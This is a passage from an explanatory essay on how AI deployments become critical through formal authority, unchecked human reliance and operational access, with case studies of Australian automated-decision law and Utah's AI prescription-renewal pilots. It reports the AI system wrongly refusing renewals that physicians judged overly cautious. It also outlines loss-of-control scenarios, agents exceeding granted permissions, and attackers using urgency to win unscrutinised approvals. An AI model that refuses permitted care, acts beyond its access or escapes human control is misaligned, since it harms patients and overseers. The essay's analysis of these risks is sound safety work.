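# Three ways an AI system becomes critical: formal authority, unchecked reliance and operational access

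## What makes an AI system critical, and the three ways it happens

An AI system is critical to the extent that, if it errs, stops or acts against its operators' wishes, serious harm could follow before anyone can correct it. Lawmakers applied the word well before AI to infrastructure, where the main worry is that it will stop working. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, quotes the USA Patriot Act of 2001, which reserves the label for systems so vital that their "incapacity or destruction" would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy or public health. That description fits a power station well but an AI system only in part, because an AI system can also do harm while it is running, by giving wrong answers that people act on or by taking actions that nobody wanted.

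Criticality is a property of a deployment, meaning one model in one setting, with its tools, configuration and accountable owner. Stix and colleagues compare two military uses of AI, one that scans and transliterates archival documents and one in an active targeting system, and count only the targeting system as high-stakes. The safety frameworks that AI companies publish mostly start from the model instead. Many of those listed in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) tie safeguards to what a model can do in tests, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. These tests are useful before release, but they don't show whether a hospital that has installed the model could still run its pharmacy without it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds a similar gap in the EU AI Act, which mainly regulates models and systems as separate technical objects, although their risks also depend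 on their surroundings, tools and permissions.

### Severity, detection and reversal

To judge how critical a deployment is, an assessor needs to know how bad the worst outcome would be, how soon anyone would notice it, and whether anyone could undo it.

Mistakes that involve the same sum of money can range from a nuisance to a disaster for the people affected. Suppose three programs each make a £500,000 mistake. A payroll program underpays 10,000 employees by £50 each. They complain on payday, and the employer makes up the shortfall within a week. A trading program buys the wrong shares, and the traders see the loss within minutes but cannot reverse the purchase. A benefits program wrongly refuses 100 people £5,000 each. Most of them assume the refusal was correct, and nobody discovers the error for two years, by which time back payment cannot restore a lost home.

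*Intelligent AI Delegation*, by the Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), uses "criticality" more narrowly, to mean a task's importance and the severity of the consequences if it goes badly. The paper treats reversibility as a separate property. Its examples of irreversible acts are executing a trade, deleting a database and sending an external email, while its reversible examples are drafting an email and flagging a database entry. It also lists verifiability, the difficulty and cost of checking a result. Stix and colleagues rank harms by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and by persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it starts).

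Neither scheme has a separate criterion for how long an error would go unnoticed, though verifiability comes close. There should be one because even a reversible error stays in place until someone notices it. A deployment is therefore highly critical when its worst outcome is severe and either nobody would notice in time or nobody could put it right. A severe error that someone catches within a minute and fully reverses within an hour is much less worrying.

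### Authority, dependence and access

An AI system can become critical in three ways. Formal authority is the right to make decisions that law, contract or an organisation's own rules grant to a system. De facto dependence means that people no longer check a system's output when they rely on it, or could no longer do without it. Operational access is what a system can technically do through its credentials, permissions and connected tools. These often occur together, but each can occur alone, as three invented cases show.

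An AI system can have formal authority without unchecked reliance or operational access. Suppose a housing association adopts a rule that a scoring program's ranking determines who gets the next vacant flat. The program runs on a computer with no connection to any other and prints a list. Two officers still rank every application by hand, so they could go back to using their own rankings tomorrow. They report discrepancies to the board, which can change the rule for the future but cannot alter an allocation. Even when the officers see that the program has made an error, they must follow its ranking.

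In a hospital pharmacy, policy requires a pharmacist to set every dose. An AI assistant shows a suggested dose on a separate screen and has no connection to the prescribing system. After a year of good suggestions, the pharmacists have stopped recalculating and type in the assistant's number. The assistant has no authority to set doses and cannot change records, but a wrong suggestion will reach a patient.

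A software company uses an AI assistant to write a weekly summary of its server logs. Hardly anyone opens the summary, and the assistant has no formal authority to make decisions. The engineer who installed it was in a hurry and gave it an administrator's password, which also lets it delete customers' records. The system would still rank near the bottom if judged by its importance to the business.

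### Who decides when the boss does not know

The distinction between formal authority and dependence is older than AI. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) separated formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. They observed that shareholders have limited control over their board, that top executives may dominate the board, and that those executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose. They attributed this to unequal information, an idea they took from the sociologist Max Weber.

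Their model has a superior, whom economists call the principal, and a subordinate. (Aghion and Tirole call the subordinate "the agent", a word with another meaning in AI.) The two face at least three possible projects that look identical at the start. Each of them would do badly enough under at least one project that neither would choose blindly. Both investigate, which takes effort. The principal has probability $E$ of learning what every project is worth, and the subordinate has probability $e$. The subordinate then makes a proposal, and the principal, who holds the formal right to decide, picks a project or none.

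If the principal is informed, she picks her own favourite, worth $B$ to her. If she is not and the subordinate is, she accepts his proposal, which on average is worth $\alpha B$, where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well his interests match hers. If neither is informed, nothing happens. Her expected payoff, with $g_P(E)$ for the cost of her effort, is

$$u_P = EB + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B - g_P(E).$$

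In this model, she has good reason to rubber-stamp the proposal even if she isn't lazy. She expects to gain something by accepting it, whereas doing nothing gains her nothing and picking at random could be ruinous.

The subordinate has real authority whenever the principal is uninformed and he is informed, which happens with probability $(1-E)e$. Take a well-informed subordinate, with $e = 0.9$, and let the principal's chance of being informed fall:

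| Principal informed ($E$) | Principal's own choice prevails | Subordinate's proposal goes through | Nothing happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.09 |

The subordinate's real authority rises from 0.36 to 0.81, although the rules stay the same. In all three rows, an organisation chart would show the principal in charge.

$E$ falls when a principal has many subordinates, and so less attention for each, or when a decision is urgent and leaves less time to investigate. Aghion and Tirole show that both make rubber-stamping more likely. Tomašev and colleagues apply the first point to AI, asking how many systems one expert can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate. An attacker can also exploit urgency. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), a paper on the security of AI agents, describes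 an adversary creating conditions in which a person approves an action without scrutiny because the system has presented it as urgent.

Competence also lowers $E$, because in the model the principal checks less when the subordinate is better informed. She also checks less when his interests are closer to hers. A human subordinate works harder when he expects to be overruled less often, so $e$ rises as $E$ falls, and the table understates the shift because it holds $e$ at 0.9. Software does not work harder when it is checked less, so a fixed $e$ is probably the better assumption for an AI system, at least until someone upgrades the system.

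Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapted the model to include an AI system. The AI learns the right answer with some probability at no extra cost, and a human decides how much effort to put into finding it independently. The better the AI, the less the human gains from that effort, and they worry that people will "fall asleep at the wheel". Under the simplest cost function they use, if the AI has the final say and its chance of knowing the answer rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the human's own chance of finding it falls from 0.5 to 0.1.

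Letting the human keep the right to decide slows this decline but doesn't stop it. If the AI's preferred option gives the human 80% of the benefit he would get from his own, the same improvement cuts his chance of knowing the answer from 0.6 to 0.28. In some versions of the model, an organisation even does better with a less reliable AI because people stay attentive. The model assumes idealised, self-interested workers, and real reviewers may be more conscientious or more tired. Still, the results suggest that a rule that puts a human in charge isn't enough to ensure that he is informed.

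In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026), of the Bank for International Settlements, applies the distinction to AI systems that companies buy for decision support. A system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep formal sign-off. Park adds that the customer can adjust its prompts and workflows but cannot change the priorities that the vendor trained into the model. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the vendor partly sets $\alpha$, and the principal may not know its value.

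Aghion and Tirole point out in a footnote that an uninformed principal's formal authority becomes wholly ineffective in their model only because of the payoffs they chose. If one of the plausible projects would lose her money, she can refuse to approve anything until the subordinate proves that his proposal is not that one. A reviewer who cannot check everything may likewise keep some control by demanding evidence about the worst outcome, if she can verify that evidence.

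The other limit is that the basic model runs only once. It covers people who do not check the assistant's work, but leaves out people who could no longer do that work themselves. Pharmacists who stopped recalculating last year could presumably start again now. After ten years, with new staff who never learned, perhaps they could not, and the hospital would then suffer if the assistant merely stopped working. De facto dependence includes both the failure to check and the inability to do the work, and in that respect is wider than real authority.

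### What a program can do, whatever it may do

Aghion and Tirole's model ends when the party in control picks a project. They assume that whoever decides can also have the decision carried out, and that nothing happens unless someone has picked it. This is a reasonable simplification for a company where a manager without approval usually has no budget either. It fails for the log-summary assistant, which has no decision right and no influence over anyone's judgement but can still delete the customers' records.

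By the early 1970s, many people were sharing one computer, and its designers had to stop one user's program from reading or damaging another's files. In 1974 Jerome Saltzer, writing about an early shared system called Multics, stated the rule now known as least privilege. Every program and every privileged user "should operate using the least amount of privilege necessary to complete the job", as quoted in Seamons's lecture slides (2017). The following year, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* described the wider field of access control, the mechanisms that determine who may use or change stored information. Least privilege limits damage without anyone having to predict how a program will go wrong. For example, a program that has no access to payroll records can't damage them because of a bug, a thief or a misunderstood instruction.

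A credential is what a program presents to prove which account it is acting for, such as a password, a digital key, or a temporary code called a token. A permission is a particular form of access that the account has. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of permission to read versus permission to write. A program with read access can look at a customer's address, while write access lets it change or delete the address. Write access is usually more dangerous, but read access can also cause harm. For example, a program that can read medical files and send email can send the files to a stranger.

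These terms matter more for AI now that many systems are agents, which can use tools to take actions. The language model in an agent still produces only text. An ordinary program around it detects text in a set format that requests an action, such as looking up an order or issuing a refund. The program carries out the request with the credentials it holds and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next request, until the task ends. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent by its model, tools, environment and privileges, and attributes the risk to privileges beyond the minimum that the task requires.

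According to *Accountable partial understanding*, the risk differs between a program that only summarises code and one that can modify security-sensitive code, and between a system that recommends cutting a computer off from the network and one that can do so itself. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from AI scientists in several countries, describes agents as rapidly becoming more powerful and common in an ecosystem that generally lacks standard safety practices.

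A permission in this sense is a setting that the computer enforces, which makes it stronger than an instruction to the agent. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a research agent that is technically able to construct a valid order to a stockbroker although nobody has authorised it to place one. Instructions may steer such an agent away from trading, but they do not by themselves prevent it. Similarly, an organisation can describe a system as "read-only" in all its documents and still give it a password that lets it change data.

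Least privilege is also harder to apply to an agent than to the programs Saltzer had in mind. In *Access Control for Agentic AI*, Wei and Xiong (2026) attribute this to sixty years of access control built on the assumption that trusted code fixes in advance what a program will request. An agent's requests depend on a plan it forms as it works, partly in response to what it reads. In their example, an agent could produce a report by drafting it locally from approved records or by sending the same records to an outside analysis service. Permissions limited to exactly what the second plan needs would formally satisfy least privilege but still let the agent disclose records the task didn't require it to disclose.

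Practice lags well behind even the 1974 rule. Wei and Xiong report a 2026 survey of servers that offer tools to agents over the internet through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. Of 7,973 live servers, two in five exposed tools without requiring proof of identity. The researchers also tested 119 servers that used a standard login system and found at least one flaw in the login system of each. The survey does not show how much harm the exposed tools could do, and some may be trivial.

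### Why the difference matters for catastrophic risk

People normally have several chances to step in between a machine's mistake and lasting harm, and each route removes a different one. Formal authority removes the right to refuse, as with the housing officers who can see that an allocation is wrong but must carry it out. De facto dependence removes the person who would have noticed the mistake. It can also make switching the system off impractical, because the work would stop too. Operational access removes the time between an output and its effect, when somebody might have caught the error. A safeguard that restores one of these chances may not restore the others. The pharmacy's rule that a human must approve every dose, for example, was in force throughout.

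Stix and colleagues apply similar ideas to large-scale disaster. They expect competition and profit to push capable AI systems into high-stakes settings with increasingly broad access, until society reaches what they call a "state of vulnerability". In that state, a single malfunction could start a loss of control, a term they use for outcomes ranging from severe but containable damage to human extinction. The malfunction could be a technical fault or misalignment, in which a system's goals differ from what people intended. Because no one can guarantee that a system will never malfunction while it is in service, they conclude that most paths out of that state end badly and that society would have to contain the danger indefinitely.

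The premise that malfunctions will happen is hard to dispute. The argument depends much more on the claim that one of them will be catastrophic, which Stix and colleagues support with a theoretical argument but no estimate of probability. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, are stricter and want separate evidence for each link in the chain leading to catastrophe: the first failure, its spread, the failure of people to intervene, and the failure to recover afterwards. They also deny that handing decisions to AI is by itself a permanent loss of human control, since people may keep effective decision rights, ways to replace the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement.

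## Describing the system to be assessed

Before examining any of the three routes, an assessor has to write down what she is assessing, and a model's name provides very little of that description. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a product that has read-only credentials in a sealed test environment and production credentials in the company's live systems. The paper treats these as two different risks.

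A deployment can also become more dangerous while the model stays the same. *AI Identity* (2026), a paper on identifying AI agents, points out that someone can steal an agent's credentials or abuse its tools without touching the model. An administrator can also make the deployment more dangerous by accidentally granting the agent a permission it shouldn't have.

### An invented example: the claims assistant

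In this invented example, a health insurer uses an AI assistant to help decide claims. Every month the assistant reads 10,000 claims and recommends approving or denying each one. The recommendations are officially advisory, and a staff member confirms each one. The assistant's recommendations are wrong for 5% of claims, or 500 a month. The assistant can also write to the claims system, the database where the insurer records its decisions.

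These facts don't yet show how critical the assistant is. The harm from the 500 errors depends on how many of them staff catch, and write access might let the assistant change a decision or only add a note to a file.

Real insurers in the US may have to describe such systems to their regulators. The NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, included health insurers in its pilot of a tool for evaluating AI systems (NAIC, 2026). Fenwick's *NAIC Expands AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot Program to 12 States*, a law firm's briefing, outlines the tool's sections, which cover how much AI an insurer uses, how it governs that use, its high-risk systems and its data.

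### What to write down

Hsu and colleagues list the minimum that identifies a deployment:

- the model and its version
- the program around the model (the "harness") and its settings
- every tool the system can call, including tools on outside servers
- its credentials and the roles attached to them
- the operating environment, including who hosts the model
- the accountable owner
- the time at which this configuration was in force.

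The description of the claims assistant should name the account the assistant uses and list the records it can read and the fields it can change. "Connected to the claims system" would be too vague. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026), a proposed format for such descriptions, also covers approvals, the data the agent can reach and the agent's memory. Memory is included because notes an agent stored last month may affect its recommendations this month, even if nobody has changed a setting.

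If several agents work together, the description must also cover who may delegate what to whom and how credentials pass between them. An agent that cannot make payments itself is less restricted than it looks if it can ask another agent to pay. Hsu and colleagues therefore include whatever the second agent may do on behalf of the first. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that each agent needs a unique, stable identity and a recorded link to the person or organisation it acts for. Without these, a log might include a payment but not whose instructions led to it.

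### The Agent Reliability Profile

This list identifies a deployment but doesn't say what the system is supposed to do or what should contain it. For that, Hsu and colleagues propose a standard document called an Agent Reliability Profile. Hsu is a former acting Comptroller of the Currency, the regulator of US national banks, and several of the other contributors work with MLCommons, a non-profit. The Profile describes the scope of a deployment $D$ as

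$$S(D) = (T, O, A^+, A^-, C).$$

$T$ is the autonomy tier, or how much the system does without a person. $O$ is the operating domain, which covers the use, the data, the customers, the jurisdiction and the consequences of failure. $A^+$ and $A^-$ are the permitted and prohibited kinds of action, and $C$ is the set of controls, such as approval steps, spending caps and logs. The owner claims that the system works reliably within this scope, and a test can disprove any part of the claim. For instance, the claim about the domain is false if the system keeps working outside that domain, and the claim about controls is false if the running system lacks a documented control.

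One of the worked examples, an agent that investigates alerts about possible financial crime at a bank, resembles the claims assistant. The agent may read and analyse case data, draft a narrative and recommend what to do, but it may not close the case, contact the customer or file a report with the authorities. If it makes up a fact in a draft, it fails, however good the rest of its work. Hsu and colleagues call this kind of condition a floor. The full Profile contains the scope, the floors, the supporting evidence, the conditions under which it expires, and details of who issued it.

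The evidence for a Profile is graded at three levels. At Level 1, an organisation compiles its own documents and settings without running any tests. At Level 2, it tests the system itself, and at Level 3, an independent assessor runs the tests. The Profile's overall level is the lowest of the levels for its autonomy tier, domain, actions and controls. A Profile with independently tested controls therefore doesn't reach Level 3 if its autonomy tier rests on the owner's word.

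There are five tiers:

| Tier | What the system does | Who takes over if it cannot continue |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads or suggests, while a person does the task | Nobody needs to, since the person is doing it |
| T1 | Helps with single actions that a person starts | The person |
| T2 | Carries out several steps, with a person approving every material action | The person |
| T3 | Handles the whole task and asks for help when unsure or when a set hazard appears | The person, after a handover |
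| T4 | Acts without approval, within limits that software enforces | The system, by moving to a tested safe state |

A deployment whose limits or fallback nobody has specified gets the label U, for unprofiled, which Hsu and colleagues treat as a fault to fix. The tier depends on practice as well as settings, so a T2 system whose reviewers approve everything by reflex counts as T3. A higher tier isn't always more dangerous, since a T4 system with a well-tested safe state may be safer than a T3 system that hands control to someone who has stopped paying attention.

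The Profile sorts actions into twelve classes:

| Class | Kind of action | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Read or retrieve | Not applicable |
| A2 | Analyse or compute | Not applicable |
| A3 | Draft for a person | Fully |
| A4 | Recommend or route | Fully |
| A5 | Write to internal records | Yes |
| A6 | Commit internally, such as closing a case | Partly |
| A7 | Communicate with outsiders | With difficulty |
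| A8 | Make a limited transaction, such as blocking a card | Partly |
| A9 | Move funds | No |
| A10 | File with a regulator | No, and it has legal effect |
| A11 | Change permissions or infrastructure | No, and it increases other risks |
| A12 | Create other agents or delegate to them | It extends what the system can do |

The classes are only roughly in order of reversibility. Blocking a card comes after sending a customer a letter, although it is easier to undo. The last two classes are at the end because they can give the system more power. Judging by actions alone, Hsu and colleagues consider a fully autonomous read-only agent less risky than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval.

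### How well the Profile fits the three routes

The Profile fits operational access best. It lists what the system may and may not do, and the claim fails if the system's credentials allow anything outside the permitted action classes. It covers read access less well because the action classes leave out data leaks and theft, although the Profile separately records how sensitive the data is.

The Profile covers only part of de facto dependence. The approval logs of a T2 system can show that people have stopped checking. But the hospital pharmacy's dose assistant only makes suggestions, so it would be T0 and have no approval log. The Profile also doesn't assess whether the organisation could do without the system. At T3 it measures how quickly a person can take over a task, but that wouldn't show whether the insurer's staff could get through 10,000 claims a month unaided.

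Of the three ways a system becomes critical, formal authority fits Hsu and colleagues' classification worst. They leave the question of whose authority an agent acts on to separate identity systems, and their action classes don't capture whether an output is binding. The housing association's scoring program would be a T0 system whose only output is a "fully reversible" A4 recommendation, although its rankings are binding and the allocations are final. Even a non-binding recommendation is reversible only until someone acts on it.

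An assessor who starts from a Profile should therefore add any rule that gives the system's output formal authority, and note who would do the work if the system stopped. She should also treat the tiers as provisional, because the scheme is a working draft and Hsu and colleagues say it is an open question how consistently different reviewers would classify the same agent.

### When the policy and the settings disagree

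A Profile records the source of each important entry: a measurement, the deployed settings, a signed document or the word of a named owner. It also records when an entry has no evidence or when two sources conflict. For example, if a policy specifies read-only access but the credential also allows writing, a Level 1 Profile reports the conflict, and a Level 2 Profile involves testing what the system can actually do.

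The word "advisory" suggests that the claims assistant is at T0, making only recommendations, while staff confirmation suggests T2. But its credential allows at least A5, and A6 if it can close a claim. If the claims system automatically paid every claim marked as approved, the assistant's write access would in effect let it move funds, which is A9. An assessor in a hurry might enter "advisory, with staff confirmation" and omit the write access as a technical detail. The insurer would then have no reason to remove the permission or correct the policy.

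Such conflicts are probably common. In *The Authority Resolution Framework*, Shariff (2026) argues that an organisation's documents, software permissions and actual practice come to differ because different teams manage them on different timelines. People used to compensate for the differences with their own judgement, but an agent may not. Shariff has not yet tested the paper's proposed score for the gap between documented and practised authority, but the explanation is plausible without it. At an insurer, for example, lawyers might write the policy, the IT department issue the credential and claims managers decide how the work is done.

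### Platforms on which staff build agents

Describing every deployment separately is difficult when employees can build their own. Hsu and colleagues cite the bank BNY, which reports that 20,000 employees are building agents on its internal platform, Eliza. These agents are quick to create and easy to change, and they can share a fault. If the platform's credential template grants too much access, every agent built from it will have that access, and the individual Profiles may not show the common cause.

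The proposed solution is to give the platform its own Profile, which sets a ceiling for everything built on it. This Profile states the highest tier any agent can have without a further check, the actions the software blocks, and the limits on the data each session can access. Each agent still has its own Profile, which relies on the platform's, and much of it can be filled in automatically from the platform's records. If even one agent exceeds the ceiling, the platform's claim is false and every Profile that depends on it is void.

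This saves a lot of work, but one mistaken claim can undermine thousands of Profiles. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge this and say that nobody has yet worked out how to test such a platform thoroughly at scale. The ceiling also covers only containment, so an agent could stay well below it and still become critical, as the dose assistant did.

### Common mistakes

Many organisations rely on the vendor's description of a system. In a 2026 survey of UK financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 24% of respondents claimed deep knowledge of their third-party AI systems, against 77% for systems built in-house, and 81% relied on vendor assurance and contracts (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). Firms rated themselves, so their actual knowledge may be lower. A vendor can accurately say that its product has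 a read-only mode but may not know whether an insurer using it has turned that mode on.

Assessors can also miss agents that staff set up themselves. Practitioners interviewed for *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) agreed almost unanimously that an organisation first needs an inventory of which agents exist, who owns them, where they run and whether they are active. Few inventories are likely to be complete. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, 82% of organisations had unknown agents in their systems, but 68% of the 418 respondents said they had strong visibility of their agents (Salivio, 2026, *Unknown AI agents plague 82% of enterprises, survey finds*). The mismatch is striking, even though the survey was commissioned by Token Security, a security vendor with an interest in an alarming result.

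Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, explain why these agents are hard to find. An employee can write an agent as a script of a few dozen lines. It has no installer, so it won't appear in a list of installed products. It runs with the employee's own privileges, so a claims handler's home-made agent could change any record that the handler can change. Canale and Soulis built a detector for Windows computers that looks for signs such as connections to known AI services. In a small trial on one workstation, about one scan in three caught an agent that ran intermittently, so a clean scan is weak evidence that a computer has no agents.

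Some organisations also describe a system once and never again. Hsu and colleagues warn that a deployment can exceed its limits without anyone deciding it should, because the vendor updates the model, a tool catalogue grows or an administrator changes a credential. A new model version could, for example, change the claims assistant's 5% error rate. The two worked examples from Hsu and colleagues expire after a month, or sooner if something material changes. *AgentRiskBOM* recommends a record that people can sign, archive and compare with earlier versions. A reviewer at the insurer could then see, for example, that the assistant had gained a permission since the last description.

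## Finding what the system has been formally authorised to decide

An Agent Reliability Profile leaves out whether anyone has given a system the right to decide, so an assessor has to look for that right herself. It may be in a statute, a contract, an agreement with a regulator or an organisation's own rules. Once she has the document, she should answer six questions about it:

1. Who made the grant, and did they have the power to make it?
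2. Which decisions does it cover?
3. Does the law treat the system's output as a particular person's own decision?
4. What limits does the grant have, and when does it expire?
5. Who can override a decision or withdraw the grant?
6. How can someone affected by a decision contest it?

If she finds no such document, the system has no formal authority, however much influence it has in practice.

### Computer programs in Australian law

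In 2001, the Australian Parliament added section 6A to the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999. The section allows the Secretary, the official who heads the department, to arrange for computer programs to make decisions. The Attorney-General's Department, in *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024), counted 46 Acts with similar provisions, in areas that include migration, biosecurity and aged care. The count doesn't measure how often agencies use these powers. Most of the government's programs follow fixed rules, such as a formula for calculating a payment.

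In Australia, a program that makes a decision under an Act needs express authority in legislation, according to the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), which advises agencies on preparing bills. The note shows what the government's drafters now expect, but it is neither official policy nor a full statement of the law. A "decision" in administrative law is broadly something that settles the matter, so a program that only collects data for an official to consider does not make one. Agencies can also automate the sorting of letters without express authority, because sorting is unlikely to affect anyone's rights.

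A program can apply an unlawful method even when the law permits its use. Section 6A was already in force when the government ran Robodebt, a scheme that automatically raised debts against people who had received benefits. The scheme spread a person's annual income evenly across fortnights, which social security law did not allow as proof of a debt. A royal commission found the scheme unlawful in 2023. The member of parliament Kate Chaney cites that finding in *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) as a reason for new legislation. An assessor should therefore check the rule a program applies as well as the permission to apply it by computer.

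She should also check whether the grant extends beyond calculations, such as working out a pension from a formula, to judgements, such as whether someone is a "fit and proper person" or has made reasonable efforts to find work. Australia has no general ban on automating these judgements. However, according to the guidance note, Senate committees look at whether a provision would let a program make them, and whether fixed criteria would replace consideration of each case. An agency that wants such a provision should first take advice from the Attorney-General's Department.

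Germany's general rule is stricter. Section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act lets an authority fully automate a decision only if a legal provision permits this and the decision involves no discretion or room for judgement. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, separately restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. An assessor in Germany can start by presuming that a program may not exercise judgement, but in Australia she has to read the particular Act.

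Under the guidance note, each provision should also nominate, by position, a person with ultimate responsibility, usually a minister or the head of an agency. The law then treats the program's decisions as that person's own. This gives people affected by a decision someone to hold responsible, but the official record may attribute thousands of decisions to a Secretary who has never seen any of them.

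Naming someone responsible doesn't guarantee that anyone can correct a mistake. According to Chaney, an algorithm made the final decision on older Australians' aged-care funding for most of a year, and nobody could override it when it was wrong. After a revolt in the Senate, the government allowed overrides, but only for results that are "clearly incorrect". Chaney is campaigning for her own bill and has reason to tell the story unfavourably, but her account still shows why an assessor should ask about overrides and appeals separately. An appeal is not much use if the person who hears it cannot change the result.

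Chaney introduced her bill on 7 September 2026. It would require the whole government to disclose where it uses automated decisions, let people override high-risk ones and offer a fast review. She argues that without such a law the aged-care problem could recur elsewhere, such as in the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS). But hers is a private member's bill, not a government one, and introducing it did not change the law. An assessor should not count its safeguards unless Parliament passes it. Programs get their authority from the existing provisions, including section 6A.

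### An AI that renews prescriptions

In October 2025 the US state of Utah agreed to let an AI system from a startup called Doctronic renew patients' prescriptions. The state has published the signed text, which is still titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The Office is a state body that can temporarily set aside rules so that companies can test AI products. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the industry's regulator must also sign, which in this case was the Division of Professional Licensing.

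Neither body can set aside federal law. The Associated Press, in *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), reported that federal law technically doesn't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, but that the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. That signal is weaker than a grant of authority because the agency could change its mind.

Doctronic's system may authorise a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days if a clinician has already prescribed the drug. It first checks the patient's identity and a photograph of the label or bottle, and compares these with a national prescription record. It then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and whether the drug is working. If the case is complex or the information conflicts, it must refer the patient to a physician.

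The system may not start a new prescription, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance. It works from a list of about 190 drugs. The list also excludes injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, according to the Office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026).

The agreement reduces human review in three phases:

- **Phase 1:** for the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
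- **Phase 2:** for the next 1,000 patients, the system sends renewals directly, and physicians review every one afterwards.
- **Phase 3:** physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month.

The Office later changed the condition for leaving phase 1. Each group of drugs now moves on separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and only if the Office approves. A rarely prescribed group could therefore stay in phase 1 long after commonly prescribed groups have left.

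The date of a grant can be easy to get wrong. The parties signed this agreement on 23 and 24 October 2025, and its 12-month term ran from then. But the state announced it in early January 2026 (Deseret News, 2026), and the state's medical board later gave 6 January as the date of the agreement. Someone who relied on the announcement would have expected the grant to last until January 2027, but it ended in October 2026 unless the Office extended it. Anyone assessing Doctronic after that date needs the Office's decision on an extension as well as the original agreement.

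### How often the doctors agreed

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* explains the two agreement rates in the published results from the pilot's first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the rest, the physician asked for more information, and a second physician looked at the case. At least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

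The 91% figure is a better measure than the 97% figure, which makes the system look too good. The second physician saw only cases that the first had not approved, so the extra review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. If second physicians had also reviewed the approved cases, they would probably have questioned some of them.

The system also declined to renew prescriptions in 28% of cases. Physicians agreed with 69% of the refusals they reviewed on clinical grounds and called the other 31% overly cautious. Too much caution is safer than too little in a system like this, but a patient who runs out of medicine can also be harmed.

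These results are tentative because the sample was small and Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing, although the Office has begun an independent evaluation. The physicians also judged each case on the information the system had gathered, so they could easily miss a problem it had failed to ask about. The Office acknowledges in its memorandum that the system may not see recent blood tests or hospital notes, and that such gaps matter most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot treats. However, the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the system as often as with each other, so some of the 9% disagreement may be ordinary variation among doctors.

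The signed agreement lists physicians' agreement as a benchmark but sets no pass mark, so it is also unclear what rate would have been good enough. In a later pilot, Legion Health's system renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs and must achieve over 98% agreement in the first phase and over 99% in the second, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Doctronic's system would have failed that test on either figure, though the two pilots cover different drugs and may not measure agreement in the same way.

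### Who could stop the pilot

On 20 April 2026, eleven of the fourteen members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter calling on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of the pilot only after it had started. They argued that clinicians use renewals to adjust the dose, look for new interactions and check whether the drug still works, and that without this reassessment patients might stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

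The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician was still reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the normal standard of care. This was a good answer for phase 1, but it only postponed the disagreement, because later phases would remove the review that made the pilot safe. The officials also pointed out that the board's role is advisory.

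The board therefore had expertise but could not stop the pilot. The Office can end it at any time and for any reason. Pharmacists can refer individual renewals to a physician, and patients can ask for a human at any point. The board and the Office have since set up a joint working group, which gives the board more influence but no veto.

Under the agreement, patients who are harmed keep their right to sue. But in its terms of service, Doctronic told users that it could not be liable for malpractice, and it capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. An assessor who read only the agreement would have missed these clauses. The Office found them when it reviewed the terms, and in May 2026 it proposed that Doctronic delete the malpractice clause and stop applying the cap to renewals.

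### From renewals to first prescriptions

Utah approved three more health pilots in October 2026. They cover prescription refills, first prescriptions for acne, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). All three could eventually run without human review (Vaidya, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, 2026). The acne pilot, from Nolla Health, is the state's first to let AI issue an initial prescription (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026).

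The four prescribing pilots start with different amounts of review:

| Pilot | What the AI may do | Review at the start | Condition for less review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renew about 190 common drugs | A physician approves every renewal | 250 prescriptions in a drug group, and the Office's approval |
| Legion Health | Renew psychiatric maintenance drugs | A physician reviews each of the first 250 requests | Over 98% agreement |
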